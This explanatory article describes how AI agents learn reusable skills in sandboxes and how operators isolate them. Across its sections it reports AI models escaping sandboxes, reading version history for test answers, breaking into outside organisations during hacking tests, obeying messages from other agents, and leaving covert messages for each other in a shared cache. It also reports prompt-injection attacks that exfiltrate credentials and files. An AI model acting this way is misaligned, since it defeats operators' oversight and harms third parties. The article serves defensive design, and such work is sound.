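# Sandboxed skill learning in AI agents: how agents acquire, store and check reusable skills before using them in the world

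## What a reusable skill is and why agents practise in a sandbox

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or an email account. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the model's tool calls and enforces the operator's limits. Many harnesses also let the agent save a procedure that worked on one task, called a skill, in a skill library and load it again for later tasks. In sandboxed skill learning, the agent practises in an isolated environment, or sandbox, and a test or a person checks each skill before the agent uses it with real files, accounts and people.

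Agents save skills to avoid repeating work. An agent that solved a task yesterday will normally work out the solution again today, because the text it was reasoning over disappears when the session ends. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 65 papers on agent skills, gives the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and still treats the next one as new.

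Weber and Taneja (2026) measured this in *Making Agents More Consistent*. They asked four models to write SQL database queries for 42 questions, three times each. The plan needed was the same every time. In the three models whose reasoning is counted separately from their answers, reasoning made up 95.3 to 97.2 percent of the tokens generated (a token is a word or a piece of one). The answers were about 40 tokens long. Weber and Taneja wrote the questions themselves and chose them for their regularity, so the share is probably lower on messier work. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 5, reasoned before answering on only 4 of its 126 calls and was the most accurate of the four. This supports the claim that the reasoning is wasteful, but it also means that a skill can save little when a model already plans little. Compared with the most expensive model, stored procedures saved as many tokens as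 were used to create them after 7 reuses. Compared with Sonnet, this took 53.

*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) gives a less artificial example. An agent had to file a change request in ServiceNow, a system that companies use to track IT work, and set 12 fields in it. Without a skill, the agent made 8 tool calls and the run cost $0.51. With a skill file kept from earlier tasks, it made 5 calls and the run cost $0.34. Both runs succeeded. The three extra calls in the first run all failed. In two, the agent looked in the wrong place for the permitted values of one field, and in the third it tried to pass the data in a way that did not work. This is only one task, but it suggests that a useful skill often records which approaches fail.

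### The four parts of a skill

Jiang and colleagues define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). Write O for what the agent can observe, G for its goals, H for the history of the task so far, A for the basic actions open to it and Σ for the skills in its library. Then:

- C: O × G → {0, 1} is the applicability condition. It returns 1 when the skill fits the situation and the goal.
- π: O × H → A ∪ Σ is the policy, which picks the next action or hands over to another skill.
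- T: O × H × G → {0, 1} is the termination condition. It returns 1 when the skill has finished, successfully or not.
- R = (name, parameters, returns) is the interface through which an agent, a program or another skill calls it.

The ServiceNow skill shows what each part is for. Without C, the agent has good instructions for filing change requests but cannot tell when a task calls for them. Without T, the caller has no signal to resume, so nobody can chain the skill to a second one that notifies the approver. Without R, the know-how exists but no program can invoke it. Without π, the skill is only a label. The four parts need not be in one file, and in some systems the harness supplies C and T.

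Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills*, prefer a definition with three parts: a root document of instructions, supporting resources such as scripts and templates, and applicability conditions. This is closer to the files that developers ship. However, it has no separate part for a stopping rule and leaves the test of completion somewhere in the instructions. This makes a skill harder to check, because a tester needs to know what a finished run should look like.

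A skill differs from a tool, which is a single operation with a fixed interface, such as a web search or a file write. Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent with access to a tool still needs to know when to use it, how to combine it with others, what to do when it fails and how to check the result. A plan can cover all of this, but only for one task, after which the agent discards it. Memories of events last longer, but *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) describes them as a passive log, with no logic for acting. For example, an agent might remember that last month's change request failed on the "impact" field, whereas a skill would include the step of looking up the values in the parent table.

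Researchers use the word "skill" more loosely than these definitions suggest. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) reviewed 124 papers and found the word used for at least six kinds of object, four of which Li treats as the main cases. Code skills are functions that the agent can run, as in the Minecraft agent Voyager, and ordinary software tests can check them. Text skills are written lessons or steps. They move easily between models, but a tester can judge them only by watching how an agent behaves when it follows them. A SKILL.md package is a folder with a Markdown file of instructions and, optionally, scripts and data. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* likens this format to an onboarding guide for a new hire. The fourth kind is a change to model weights, usually a small add-on called an adapter, which works only with a compatible base model. A reviewer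 can open any of the first three kinds and look for a bad step, but has to check a weight change by probing the model and watching what it does.

The idea of a reusable skill is much older than language models. ACT-R and Soar, two long-running architectures for simulating thought, keep procedural memory (knowledge of how to act) separate from declarative memory (facts and experiences). *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains how both turn past reasoning into new rules. ACT-R merges two rules that fired in sequence and gives the result a low initial rating, so the new rule takes over only after the system has derived it several times. Soar compresses the reasoning that got it out of an impasse into a rule that it can use at once. Weber and Taneja note that both systems performed worse as learned rules accumulated, and that the remedy was to forget rules. Reinforcement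 learning, in which agents learn from rewards, gave the idea a formal definition. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defined an "option" as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩: the set I of states where it may start, a policy π giving the probability of each action in each state, and a function β giving the probability of stopping in each state. The paper's example option for opening a door is available only where there is a door. The policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open.

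Jiang and colleagues' C and T correspond to I and β. They add R, which lets other software call a skill by name, whereas in reinforcement learning a higher-level policy chooses among options. Skills also use a generalisation that Sutton and colleagues introduced so that an option could time out, which is that the stopping rule may depend on everything since the option began. "Give up after three failed attempts" needs this history because the latest screen alone does not show how many attempts came before it. *Skill-Pro* (2026) applies the triple to language-model agents and writes the start and stop conditions in plain language. This makes the conditions easy to read and edit, but the agent has to interpret them and can misjudge whether one holds.

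### Why practise in a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment, such as a container or a virtual machine, that restricts which files, network addresses, credentials and programs the agent can reach. One reason to practise there is that mistakes do less harm. An agent that learns by trial and error will sometimes delete the wrong data, but in a sandbox it deletes only a copy.

Outside the sandbox, the same error can do real harm. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a case from February 2026, when Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, tried out the agent OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox and then used it on her real one. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began rapidly deleting mail, and she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The safeguard had worked in the toy inbox,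 where mistakes did little harm, but that inbox was too small to reveal that the safeguard would fail on a full-size one. Practice is informative only to the extent that the sandbox resembles the place where the skill will run.

Agents also practise in a sandbox because an operator can reset it and run the trial again. Reinforcement learning has long used repeated trials, which Sutton and colleagues call episodes, that each end with a return to a standard starting state. Language-model agents need the repetition because their results vary. In Weber and Taneja's test, at least one of the three attempts went wrong on 14 to 24 percent of the questions, depending on the model. A single success is therefore rather weak evidence that a procedure works, and several from the same starting point are stronger evidence. Operators can seldom return a live system to its starting point. For example, once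 an agent has filed a change request, its second attempt begins in a system that already contains the first request.

However, something has to survive the reset, or the agent would learn nothing from practice. In the test environment built for *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the container, files and chat history disappear after each task and only the skill library remains. The central difficulty of this approach is that a reset undoes what the agent did but keeps what it saved. If the agent finished a practice task by switching off a security check, the sandbox contains the damage, but the saved skill carries that step into later work. Li notes more generally that such a system changes the store from which future agents will read. Weber and Taneja write of their own scripted procedures that "a bad habit is as reliable as a good one", since a saved mistake recurs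 in a way that an improvised one may not.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* names three sources of risk in agents: users, the model itself and outside attackers. Users may intend harm, or may carelessly run a destructive command that they do not understand. The model may do something that nobody asked for, and Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task. Attackers work through the tools, files and networks that the agent uses, for example by hiding instructions in content that the agent reads and then follows, which is called prompt injection. Better models do not clearly reduce the risk from the model's own behaviour, because Anthropic has found that they make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

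Each of these can affect a skill library. A user can ask the agent to save a shortcut that skips an approval. The agent can find the same shortcut while practising and keep it because it worked. An attacker can plant text that ends up in a saved procedure, and Anthropic warns that an injection saved in anything persistent loads again each time the agent starts.

### The invoice reminder

We can follow the work from start to finish with an invented example, in which a small firm wants its agent to chase late payments. The skill applies when someone asks for reminders to go out (C). The agent opens the ledger, picks out the overdue invoices, finds each customer's address, then writes and sends an email (π). It stops when every customer on the list has had one message, or when it meets an error it cannot resolve (T). Other software calls the skill by name with a cut-off date and gets back a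 list of the messages sent (R). The work is routine but awkward to learn safely. The ledger contains names and notes that outsiders supplied, so the agent reads untrusted text. It needs credentials for the ledger and the mail account. And nobody can reliably recall a sent email, even if it demands the wrong sum or discloses one customer's debts to another. The agent therefore has all three properties covered by Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. *Agents Rule of Two* advises that an agent should combine no more than two of these in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

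Work on such a skill starts in a sandbox with a copy of the ledger and a mail server that delivers nothing. The agent practises there and turns its runs into a procedure, which has to pass a test before it enters the library. The firm then has to store and maintain the skill, find out whether the library helps, and look for unsafe steps in both the skills the agent learned itself and packages from unknown sources. Next, it limits what the agent may read and send while following the skill. Finally, it releases the skill in stages, beginning with drafts that a person approves.

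## Building the sandbox

A practice sandbox should limit the damage from mistakes and let people see what the agent does. Krzyzanowski (2020) notes in *Application Sandboxing* that security researchers use sandboxes to watch how a program behaves. The builder has to choose how to separate the agent from the machine it runs on, what to let through, and how to get a finished skill out.

In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains its Claude models in three products, and what went wrong. The company now relies less on asking users to approve each action, because they came to approve almost everything, and puts most of its effort into limiting what the agent can reach. Training and filters also help, but they change only what a model tends to do, whereas removing a network route blocks the model whether it is careless or hijacked.

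### The isolation layer

To open a file or send data, a program must make a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system). The main kinds of sandbox differ in what handles these calls.

An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's commands on the computer's ordinary kernel, but with extra restrictions. On a Mac, Seatbelt checks each request against a list of permitted operations. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the commands a private view of the file system, containing only the folders that the operator put there, and can also block network access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both. Its sandboxed commands can read files but write only within the project folder, and by default they have no network access. Starting such a sandbox takes almost no time, and Anthropic found that it cut requests for the user's approval by 84 percent. However, the agent shares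 a kernel with everything else on the machine, so an exploitable flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine. Claude Code also has a privileged process outside the sandbox that determines whether to restrict each command, and a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause it to run a command without restrictions.

An ordinary container shares the host's kernel too. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* concludes that "containers don't contain", because kernels have vulnerabilities. gVisor reduces this exposure by putting a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles most system calls and passes only a narrow set of requests to the real kernel, so an attacker has to get past gVisor and then the host's restrictions. Programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some programs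 fail because gVisor does not reproduce all of Linux. Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service. The code runs on Anthropic's servers and the files last for one session, which keeps the possible damage small but leaves the agent without a lasting workspace or access to the user's files.

A virtual machine isolates the agent further by giving it a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor separates this simulated computer, the guest, from the real one, the host. An agent that gains full rights inside the guest can control the guest's kernel, but to get out it still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor or in one of the simulated devices. Anthropic chose this design for Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, because many of its users cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. Two of Cowork's six main isolation mechanisms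 operate outside the guest's kernel, so they would still work if an agent took full control of it.

| Layer | What answers system calls | Main cost | What an agent with full rights inside can still reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox (Seatbelt, bubblewrap) | The host's kernel, under extra rules | Very little delay, but a shared kernel | Any file or address the rules allow, and the whole machine through a kernel flaw |
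| Container with gVisor | A second kernel, running as a program | Slower system calls, some incompatible software | The container's files and permitted addresses, and the host through flaws in gVisor and the restrictions behind it |
| Virtual machine | The guest's own kernel | Start-up time, memory, less visibility from outside | The whole guest, shared folders and permitted addresses, and the host through a flaw in the hypervisor or its devices |

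Cowork also shows two practical drawbacks of a virtual machine. At first the whole agent ran inside it, including the loop that calls the model, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the loop outside and left only code execution inside, so that Claude could still respond and help fix the fault. The other drawback is that the software companies install to detect intruders cannot monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. Anyone who wants a full record of practice runs should therefore arrange it when building the sandbox.

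A virtual machine with the default devices is a weaker barrier than its reputation suggests. In May, Anthropic reported that the standard components in all three products had held and that the failures were in parts it had built itself. Less reassuring evidence had appeared by late summer, when Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quoted a post from the security firm Trail of Bits. The post's author concluded from an experiment with GPT 5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine will not contain an agent that is good at hacking. Even a simulated display gave the agent more to attack. The two findings are compatible, since Anthropic was describing products in ordinary use and Trail of Bits was looking at a model built for security work. A practice sandbox can usually do without the display, the shared clipboard and anything else the task does not need.

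Practice is easier to isolate than real work. An agent learning to send invoice reminders doesn't need anyone's actual files, so the limits that make claude.ai's container too restrictive for many jobs hardly matter. The firm can run the agent in a disposable container or virtual machine on a separate server, with no connection to the bookkeeper's computer. This only adds some start-up time to each trial.

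### Files, network and credentials

The isolation layer determines how hard it is for an agent to escape the sandbox, but in several of Anthropic's worst cases, the agent did the damage without escaping, using access that somebody had given it.

Files usually enter through a mount, which makes a folder on the host visible inside the sandbox. Cowork can mount a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. A permitted folder can contain a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another location, possibly outside that folder. The software therefore has to follow the link before checking whether the path is permitted. For practice, copying files in is safer than mounting them because the agent can then damage only the copies. The skill library should be mounted read-only, because an agent that can write to it directly while practising can change what later agents will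 do before anyone has tested the change.

A sandbox should block network access by default. Anthropic's best evidence for this comes from a staged attack on its own defences in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code, in what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt asked Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. On a prompt injection benchmark, by contrast, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1 percent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 percent of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. The 25 runs all used one prompt, so they measure how reliable that attack was, not how often attacks succeed in general. But a plausible cause of the gap is that Anthropic's model-level defences judge actions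 by what the user wants, and here the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of reach.

Most agents need some network access, so operators usually limit what can leave the sandbox and where it can go (egress control) with an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's programming interface, since the product cannot work without it. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this to steal a user's files. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy, a program that relays and checks outgoing traffic, allowed the upload because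 the address was on the allowlist.

Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now treats each entry as permission to do anything that anyone can do at that destination. In this case, the entry allowed uploads to any customer's account, including an attacker's. Anthropic added a second proxy, which accepts a request only if it carries the token issued to that particular virtual machine. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. This solves the reported problem, but an agent with full rights inside the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy more easily than with a control outside it.

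The firm could easily make the same mistake with the invoice skill. If it allows its mail provider's address so that the skill can send mail, the agent can write to anybody. The agent can probably also set up forwarding rules or share files, if the provider offers those functions and the agent's login permits them. The industry group CoSAI describes a real example of this kind of gap, in which an operator limited a gym-booking agent to certain endpoints but not to particular people's reservations. During practice runs, the firm should allow only its own mail server, set up to deliver nothing.

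Credentials belong outside the sandbox. In Cowork, the user's passwords and keys stay in the host's password store, and the guest receives a one-session token that has fewer rights and that Anthropic can cancel separately. A common alternative is for a proxy outside the sandbox to add the real credential to approved requests, so that the agent never sees it. Practice is simpler because stand-in services can accept invented passwords. Using invented passwords also removes a risk specific to skill learning. An agent may copy a real login into the procedure it saves, which would preserve the login after the sandbox is gone and expose it to every agent that loads the skill.

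### Stand-ins, limits and resets

Anthropic advises companies to try any unreviewed remote tool on fake data first. The invoice agent needs a substitute ledger and a substitute mailbox, and both need more thought than they appear to.

A copy of the ledger still lists real people's debts, so the firm should replace the names, addresses and amounts but keep the awkward features, such as duplicate customers, part-payments, disputed invoices and missing addresses. It should also keep the ledger at full size, since Summer Yue ran into a problem in her larger inbox that had not appeared in her toy one. The firm can give the invented email addresses a domain ending in ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that it never leads to a real site. Messages to those addresses can't be delivered even if somebody leaves the network open. Anthropic learned the value of this in one of its 2026 incidents,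 when a made-up company in a test had the same name as a real website.

The fake mailbox accepts messages and stores them where the agent cannot edit them. It should also reject some, because real mail servers do. An agent that has practised only on a server that accepts everything may save a skill that counts every reminder it sends as delivered, even those that bounce. The sandbox's clock also matters, because whether an invoice is overdue depends on the date. If the ledger is a fixed copy but the clock keeps running, the correct list of customers to remind changes from one week's trials to the next.

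Resource limits stop a trial that has gone wrong from continuing to run. They usually cover processor time, memory, disk space, number of processes and total running time. AI Engineer's outline of sandbox design treats these as separate limits, which makes sense because a program that stays within its time limit can still fill the disk. Agents also need limits on model tokens and tool calls. The firm might also cap the number of emails per run at slightly more than the number of overdue customers, so that a loop that keeps emailing the same person soon hits the cap.

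The operator restores the sandbox to its starting state between trials. The cleanest method is to destroy the container or virtual machine and build another from a fixed image. Cleaning up and reusing the same one is faster, but temporary files, running processes and saved logins can all survive, according to AI Engineer's outline. Agents do use such leftovers. Anthropic has seen Claude models look through a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. Suppose the invoice agent's first trial leaves a file of overdue customers in a temporary folder. On the second trial, the agent finds the file, skips the ledger and succeeds. It may then save a skill that starts by reading a file that will not exist in real use.

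Restoring the machine does not restore services outside it. The fake mailbox, the ledger server and any store that several sandboxes share each need their own reset.

### Getting a skill out

The sandbox exists to produce a skill, so at least one file has to leave, and this export channel can undo much of the isolation. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, reports on research that the firm Pillar Security published in July 2026. A coding agent stayed inside its sandbox but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran.

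Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of a related fault in Claude Code, which let attacks take effect before the user had agreed to anything. In the most direct attack, a developer downloaded a project whose settings file specified a command to run at start-up. Claude Code read the settings and ran the command before it asked whether the developer trusted the folder. Anthropic changed the program so that it reads a project's settings only after the user has accepted the folder.

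The written instructions in a skill file are dangerous, as well as its scripts. An ordinary program treats instructions as text, but an agent that loads them as a skill will act on them, using whatever access it has at the time. Removing a script's permission to run protects against the script but not the written instructions. Anthropic encountered this problem after its red-team exercise, when staff shared the successful prompt on the company's Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read Slack, so the team added a distinctive string to the thread to help it notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

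A safe export rule therefore has to keep new skills away from agents as well as from programs. One version goes as follows:

1. Before practice starts, the operator lists the files that may leave, with a type and maximum size for each. For the invoice skill these might be SKILL.md, one script and a small sample ledger.
2. When the run ends, the harness stops the sandbox, so that nothing inside can change a file during copying.
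3. A separate process, which takes no instructions from the agent, copies the listed files and ignores everything else. It refuses symbolic links and does not open, unpack or run anything.
4. The process puts the copies in a holding area as inert data. They have no permission to run, and no agent, editor or harness loads files from that folder automatically.
5. A file moves on only through the admission test, the check that a proposed skill must pass before it enters the library. The test opens the file in a fresh sandbox.

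Docker's *17,600 Actions* similarly recommends that agents in general have controls on where they can write anything that lasts, and separate permissions for reading and writing. Docker sells container software, so it has an interest in the subject, but the advice does not depend on its products. The rule also applies to software brought in from outside. A critic quoted in The Stack argues that an agent needing extra software should ask an outside person or agent to put it in a read-only location.

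The rule prevents an agent from improving its library in the middle of a task. It also has a gap that is easy to miss, because the trajectory (the record of what the agent saw and did) leaves the sandbox too. In many systems, another model reads this record to write the skill. If a customer has hidden an instruction in a ledger note, the record will contain that instruction. The model that reads the record should therefore also work in a sandbox, with no access to the real ledger or mailbox.

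### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed sandbox failures that had let their models enter other organisations' systems. OpenAI (2026) reported that models taking a test of hacking ability had escaped an isolated environment through the one network service the environment was allowed to use, and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found six in which Claude models reached the open internet and entered the systems of three organisations. A partner's test environment had left the internet accessible by mistake.

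The conditions were unusual because the companies had told the models to break into things and had switched off safeguards that their public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the tendency to compromise infrastructure on the same test can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and harness of the public ChatGPT. An agent practising invoice reminders is much less likely to attack its sandbox. But Anthropic's case resulted from a wrong setting that neither the company nor its partner had noticed, without any attack on the sandbox, and a small firm can make the same mistake.

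The wording of the instructions added to the trouble. Anthropic's prompt falsely stated that the model had no internet access, and the models took the real systems they found to be part of the exercise. The company now recommends phrasing limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions. An instruction still applies when the settings are wrong. This phrasing also matters for skill learning, because an agent told that its emails go nowhere may practise carelessly and save a procedure without the checks that real sending needs.

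Impossible tasks seem to push agents towards the sandbox's boundary. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every task is solvable before they run it. In the invoice sandbox, a customer with no address anywhere is a useful case only if the agent can report the missing address and still succeed, since otherwise the set-up rewards it for inventing one.

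Both companies then rebuilt their defences. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now requires that, by default, hacking tests run with no internet access except a connection to the model, and that the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox. Someone must verify this before every evaluation. A classifier also monitors for escape attempts and can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. Before a long series of runs, testers should ask the model to look for a way out, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. Anthropic searched its recent tests and found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox. It found several wrong settings that models had used, but none led to harm outside.

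OpenAI separated its workloads more strictly and redesigned its network controls so that a single compromised service should not give access to the internet. It also made it compulsory to monitor the written reasoning of its more capable models during training and tests that involve tool use. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that in October the company ended internet access for its most advanced models during training.

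OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company set its best models to attack its new, stronger defences. The models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's confidence in the boundary therefore depends on repeated attempts to break it, which a small firm cannot afford. Such a firm is better off keeping little worth stealing inside the sandbox and allowing only the routes out that the task needs.

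### Whether sandboxing is enough

By autumn the companies had stopped treating isolation as sufficient for their strongest models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists sandboxing alongside training, blocking safeguards and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the reason was that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Stronger isolation might in principle solve this problem.

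In September, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raised a different objection in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), starting from a detail of the OpenAI incident. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but shared a package cache, a store of software for installation. They discovered they could leave messages for one another there, and the messages changed what the recipients did. In the passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green calls these the two halves of a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. One half is a text that hijacks an agent, and the other is an agent that carries the text to the next. Green then imagines people's personal agents in place of the training runs, and email, Slack or shared documents in place of the cache. Even if each agent were isolated except for the channels it needs for its work, the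 worm would travel through those channels.

There is good evidence that one agent's message can redirect another. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it recognised an action as unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Green also mentions OpenAI research in which models passed on self-copying prompt injections, though nobody had yet seen one in the wild.

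Whether such a text would spread widely is less certain. If each hijacked agent exposes k others to the text, and each of those has a probability p of obeying it and passing it on, the number of hijacked agents grows only when k × p is greater than 1. If p is 0.1 percent, Anthropic's benchmark figure for a single attempt, each agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others. At 5 percent, the figure after many adaptive attempts, it would have to reach more than 20. These estimates are rough because the benchmark measured whether an attack succeeded, not whether the model passed it on. With a less resistant model, each agent would have to reach fewer others. Some of OpenAI's agents also read the messages and refused to take part. Green has shown that the ingredients exist, but a large outbreak also needs susceptible models and well-connected agents.

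Making the shared cache read-only for the agents would have stopped them from leaving messages in it. This kind of fix largely works for practice, because agents that are learning separately don't need to write anything the others can read. It doesn't work when an agent needs the channel to do its job, as the invoice agent needs email. CoSAI distinguishes between a sandbox, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, and the separate limits needed to control what it may do there.

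Skill learning falls between these cases. Practice runs can be isolated from one another, but the skill library persists, and many agents read it in order to follow what it contains. In that respect it is a better carrier for Green's worm than a package cache, where agents had to find the messages by chance. The holding area breaks the automatic loop, because no agent can write directly to what the next one loads. A harmful instruction can still get through if it passes the admission test, even with a stronger sandbox.

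## Turning practice into a skill

Inside the sandbox, an agent learns a skill through a loop. A person or a model chooses a practice task, and the agent attempts it. A verifier, which may be a test, a person or another model, judges the result. The agent tries again with that feedback until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Then a model, often the same one, reads the trajectory and writes down the part worth keeping.

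A fault early in the loop carries through to the skill. If the tasks are too hard, the agent has no successes to learn from. If the verifier accepts a failed run, the agent saves a procedure that doesn't work. If the writer copies the run too closely, the skill solves only that task.

### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) applied this loop to Minecraft, a game with no set goal in which players need simpler tools to collect the materials for better ones. The agent, also called Voyager, used the language model GPT-4 and learned without changing the model's weights.

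GPT-4 chose the practice tasks. Its instructions were to aim for discovering as many different things as possible, but not to propose anything too hard yet. They also listed what the agent was carrying, what was nearby, its health, and its completed and failed tasks. An agent that starts in a desert, for example, should learn to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron. Researchers call such a sequence of tasks a curriculum.

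For each task, GPT-4 wrote a JavaScript function. Its prompt included the five saved skills that looked most relevant, so a new function could call old ones, and it asked for generic code because later functions would build on it. The program then ran in the game and produced up to three kinds of feedback:

- The game reported what was missing, for example that an iron chestplate needed seven more ingots.
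- The code interpreter reported errors. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft, the error led it to craft a wooden axe instead.
- A second copy of GPT-4 read the task and the agent's state, judged whether the agent had finished, and suggested what to change if it had not.

GPT-4 revised the function until the second copy approved it, and Voyager then saved the function. If four rounds failed, Voyager moved on to another task and could retry the first one later.

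In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average and its first iron tool after 21. AutoGPT, the best of the others, needed 92 and 135 rounds. Voyager was also the only one to make a diamond tool, though in only one of three runs. The other agents were designed for text tasks, and Wang and colleagues had to adapt them to the game, so these ratios probably overstate Voyager's advantage.

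Without its skill library, Voyager reached wooden and stone tools about as fast as the full version, but took 29 rounds to reach iron and never reached diamond. On four unfamiliar tasks in a new world, the full version succeeded in all 12 attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds per task, while the version without the library succeeded in 11 and averaged 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT went from no successes to 4 when it was given Voyager's library. The library therefore saved between a fifth and a half of the rounds on new tasks, but most of Voyager's ability came from the rest of its loop.

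Removing other parts reduced performance far more. With tasks in random order, the agent found 93 percent fewer items, because many tasks are impossible until it has the right tools. A curriculum designed by hand also did worse than GPT-4's. Without the self-check, the agent found 73 percent fewer items, since it could no longer tell when to retry and when to move on. The agent found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the weaker GPT-3.5 did.

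The self-check was another model's opinion, and it made mistakes. It once failed to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Rejecting a success only wastes a few rounds, whereas approving a failure would put a broken skill in the library. Success is fairly easy to judge in Minecraft because it usually shows up in the inventory. It is harder to judge when an agent emails a request for payment, because a message with the wrong sum looks much like a correct one in the outbox.

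### Finding out what to practise

On an unfamiliar website, an agent first has to discover what there is to learn. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) had a model look at a page and propose useful shortcuts that were not yet in the library. The model scored each proposal on its usefulness and the number of clicks it would save, then picked the one with the highest total. The agent practised the chosen task, and another model judged from the action log and screenshots whether it had succeeded.

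After a success, the model turned the run into a Python function with notes on how earlier uses had gone. An automatic check looked for common coding mistakes. In the last stage, which Zheng and colleagues call honing, the agent ran the function and fixed it if it broke. When a function needed inputs, a model invented some for the test. The agent spent 160 rounds on each website, and later functions began to call earlier ones.

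With these skills, the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o rose from 22.6 to 29.8 percent on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on simulated shops, forums and other sites. On 57 tasks on four live websites, it rose from 40.2 to 56.2 percent. The smaller GPT-4o-mini also improved on WebArena, from 9.2 to 14.1 percent, when it used the stronger model's functions. Agents still sometimes overlooked a suitable function or gave it bad inputs. For example, one agent that was asked for cookie recipes without nuts searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts" and got no results.

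Zheng and colleagues compared agents with and without the finished library, but did not remove practice or honing separately. Their results therefore don't show how much each stage contributed, or whether a model could have written equally good functions just by looking at the pages. On the live websites, they told the agent not to create accounts or contact people, and checked its actions by hand during the evaluation. An invoice agent's job is to contact people, so it could not practise under that rule and needs the fake mailbox.

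Sometimes the agent has no reliable judge. In *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), the agent built its own tests from public documents. It looked up facts that anyone could check, such as the number of rows in a well-known dataset, and a separate model session turned them into automatic tests. The agent drafted its skills, tried them in a sandbox, and revised them for up to three rounds. If a failure seemed to come from missing knowledge rather than a bug, the agent went back to the documents.

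On SkillsBench, a test of agents across 11 fields, this raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 25.5 to 43.6 percent, close to the 44.5 percent it reached with human-written skills. Skills that Opus wrote in one pass from its own knowledge lowered its score slightly, to 23.9 percent. Yan and colleagues built a set of skills for each task they tested, so the figures measure how well the agent prepared for a known task and are weak evidence of how well the skills would transfer to new ones. The agent also needed the web, so a firm that blocks network access during practice would have to collect the documents beforehand.

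### Code or text

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, looked at whether an agent should save its skills as programs or as written instructions. Their method, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), learns while the agent works through a series of web tasks:

1. The agent attempts a task, and a model judges whether it succeeded. Only apparent successes go further.
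2. ASI deletes steps that caused errors and shortens the agent's reasoning to one sentence per step.
3. A model writes one or more functions that cover parts of the run, then rewrites the run so that it calls them.
4. ASI cuts off every basic action after the last function call.
5. The agent starts the task again, follows the shortened run, and works out the rest for itself.
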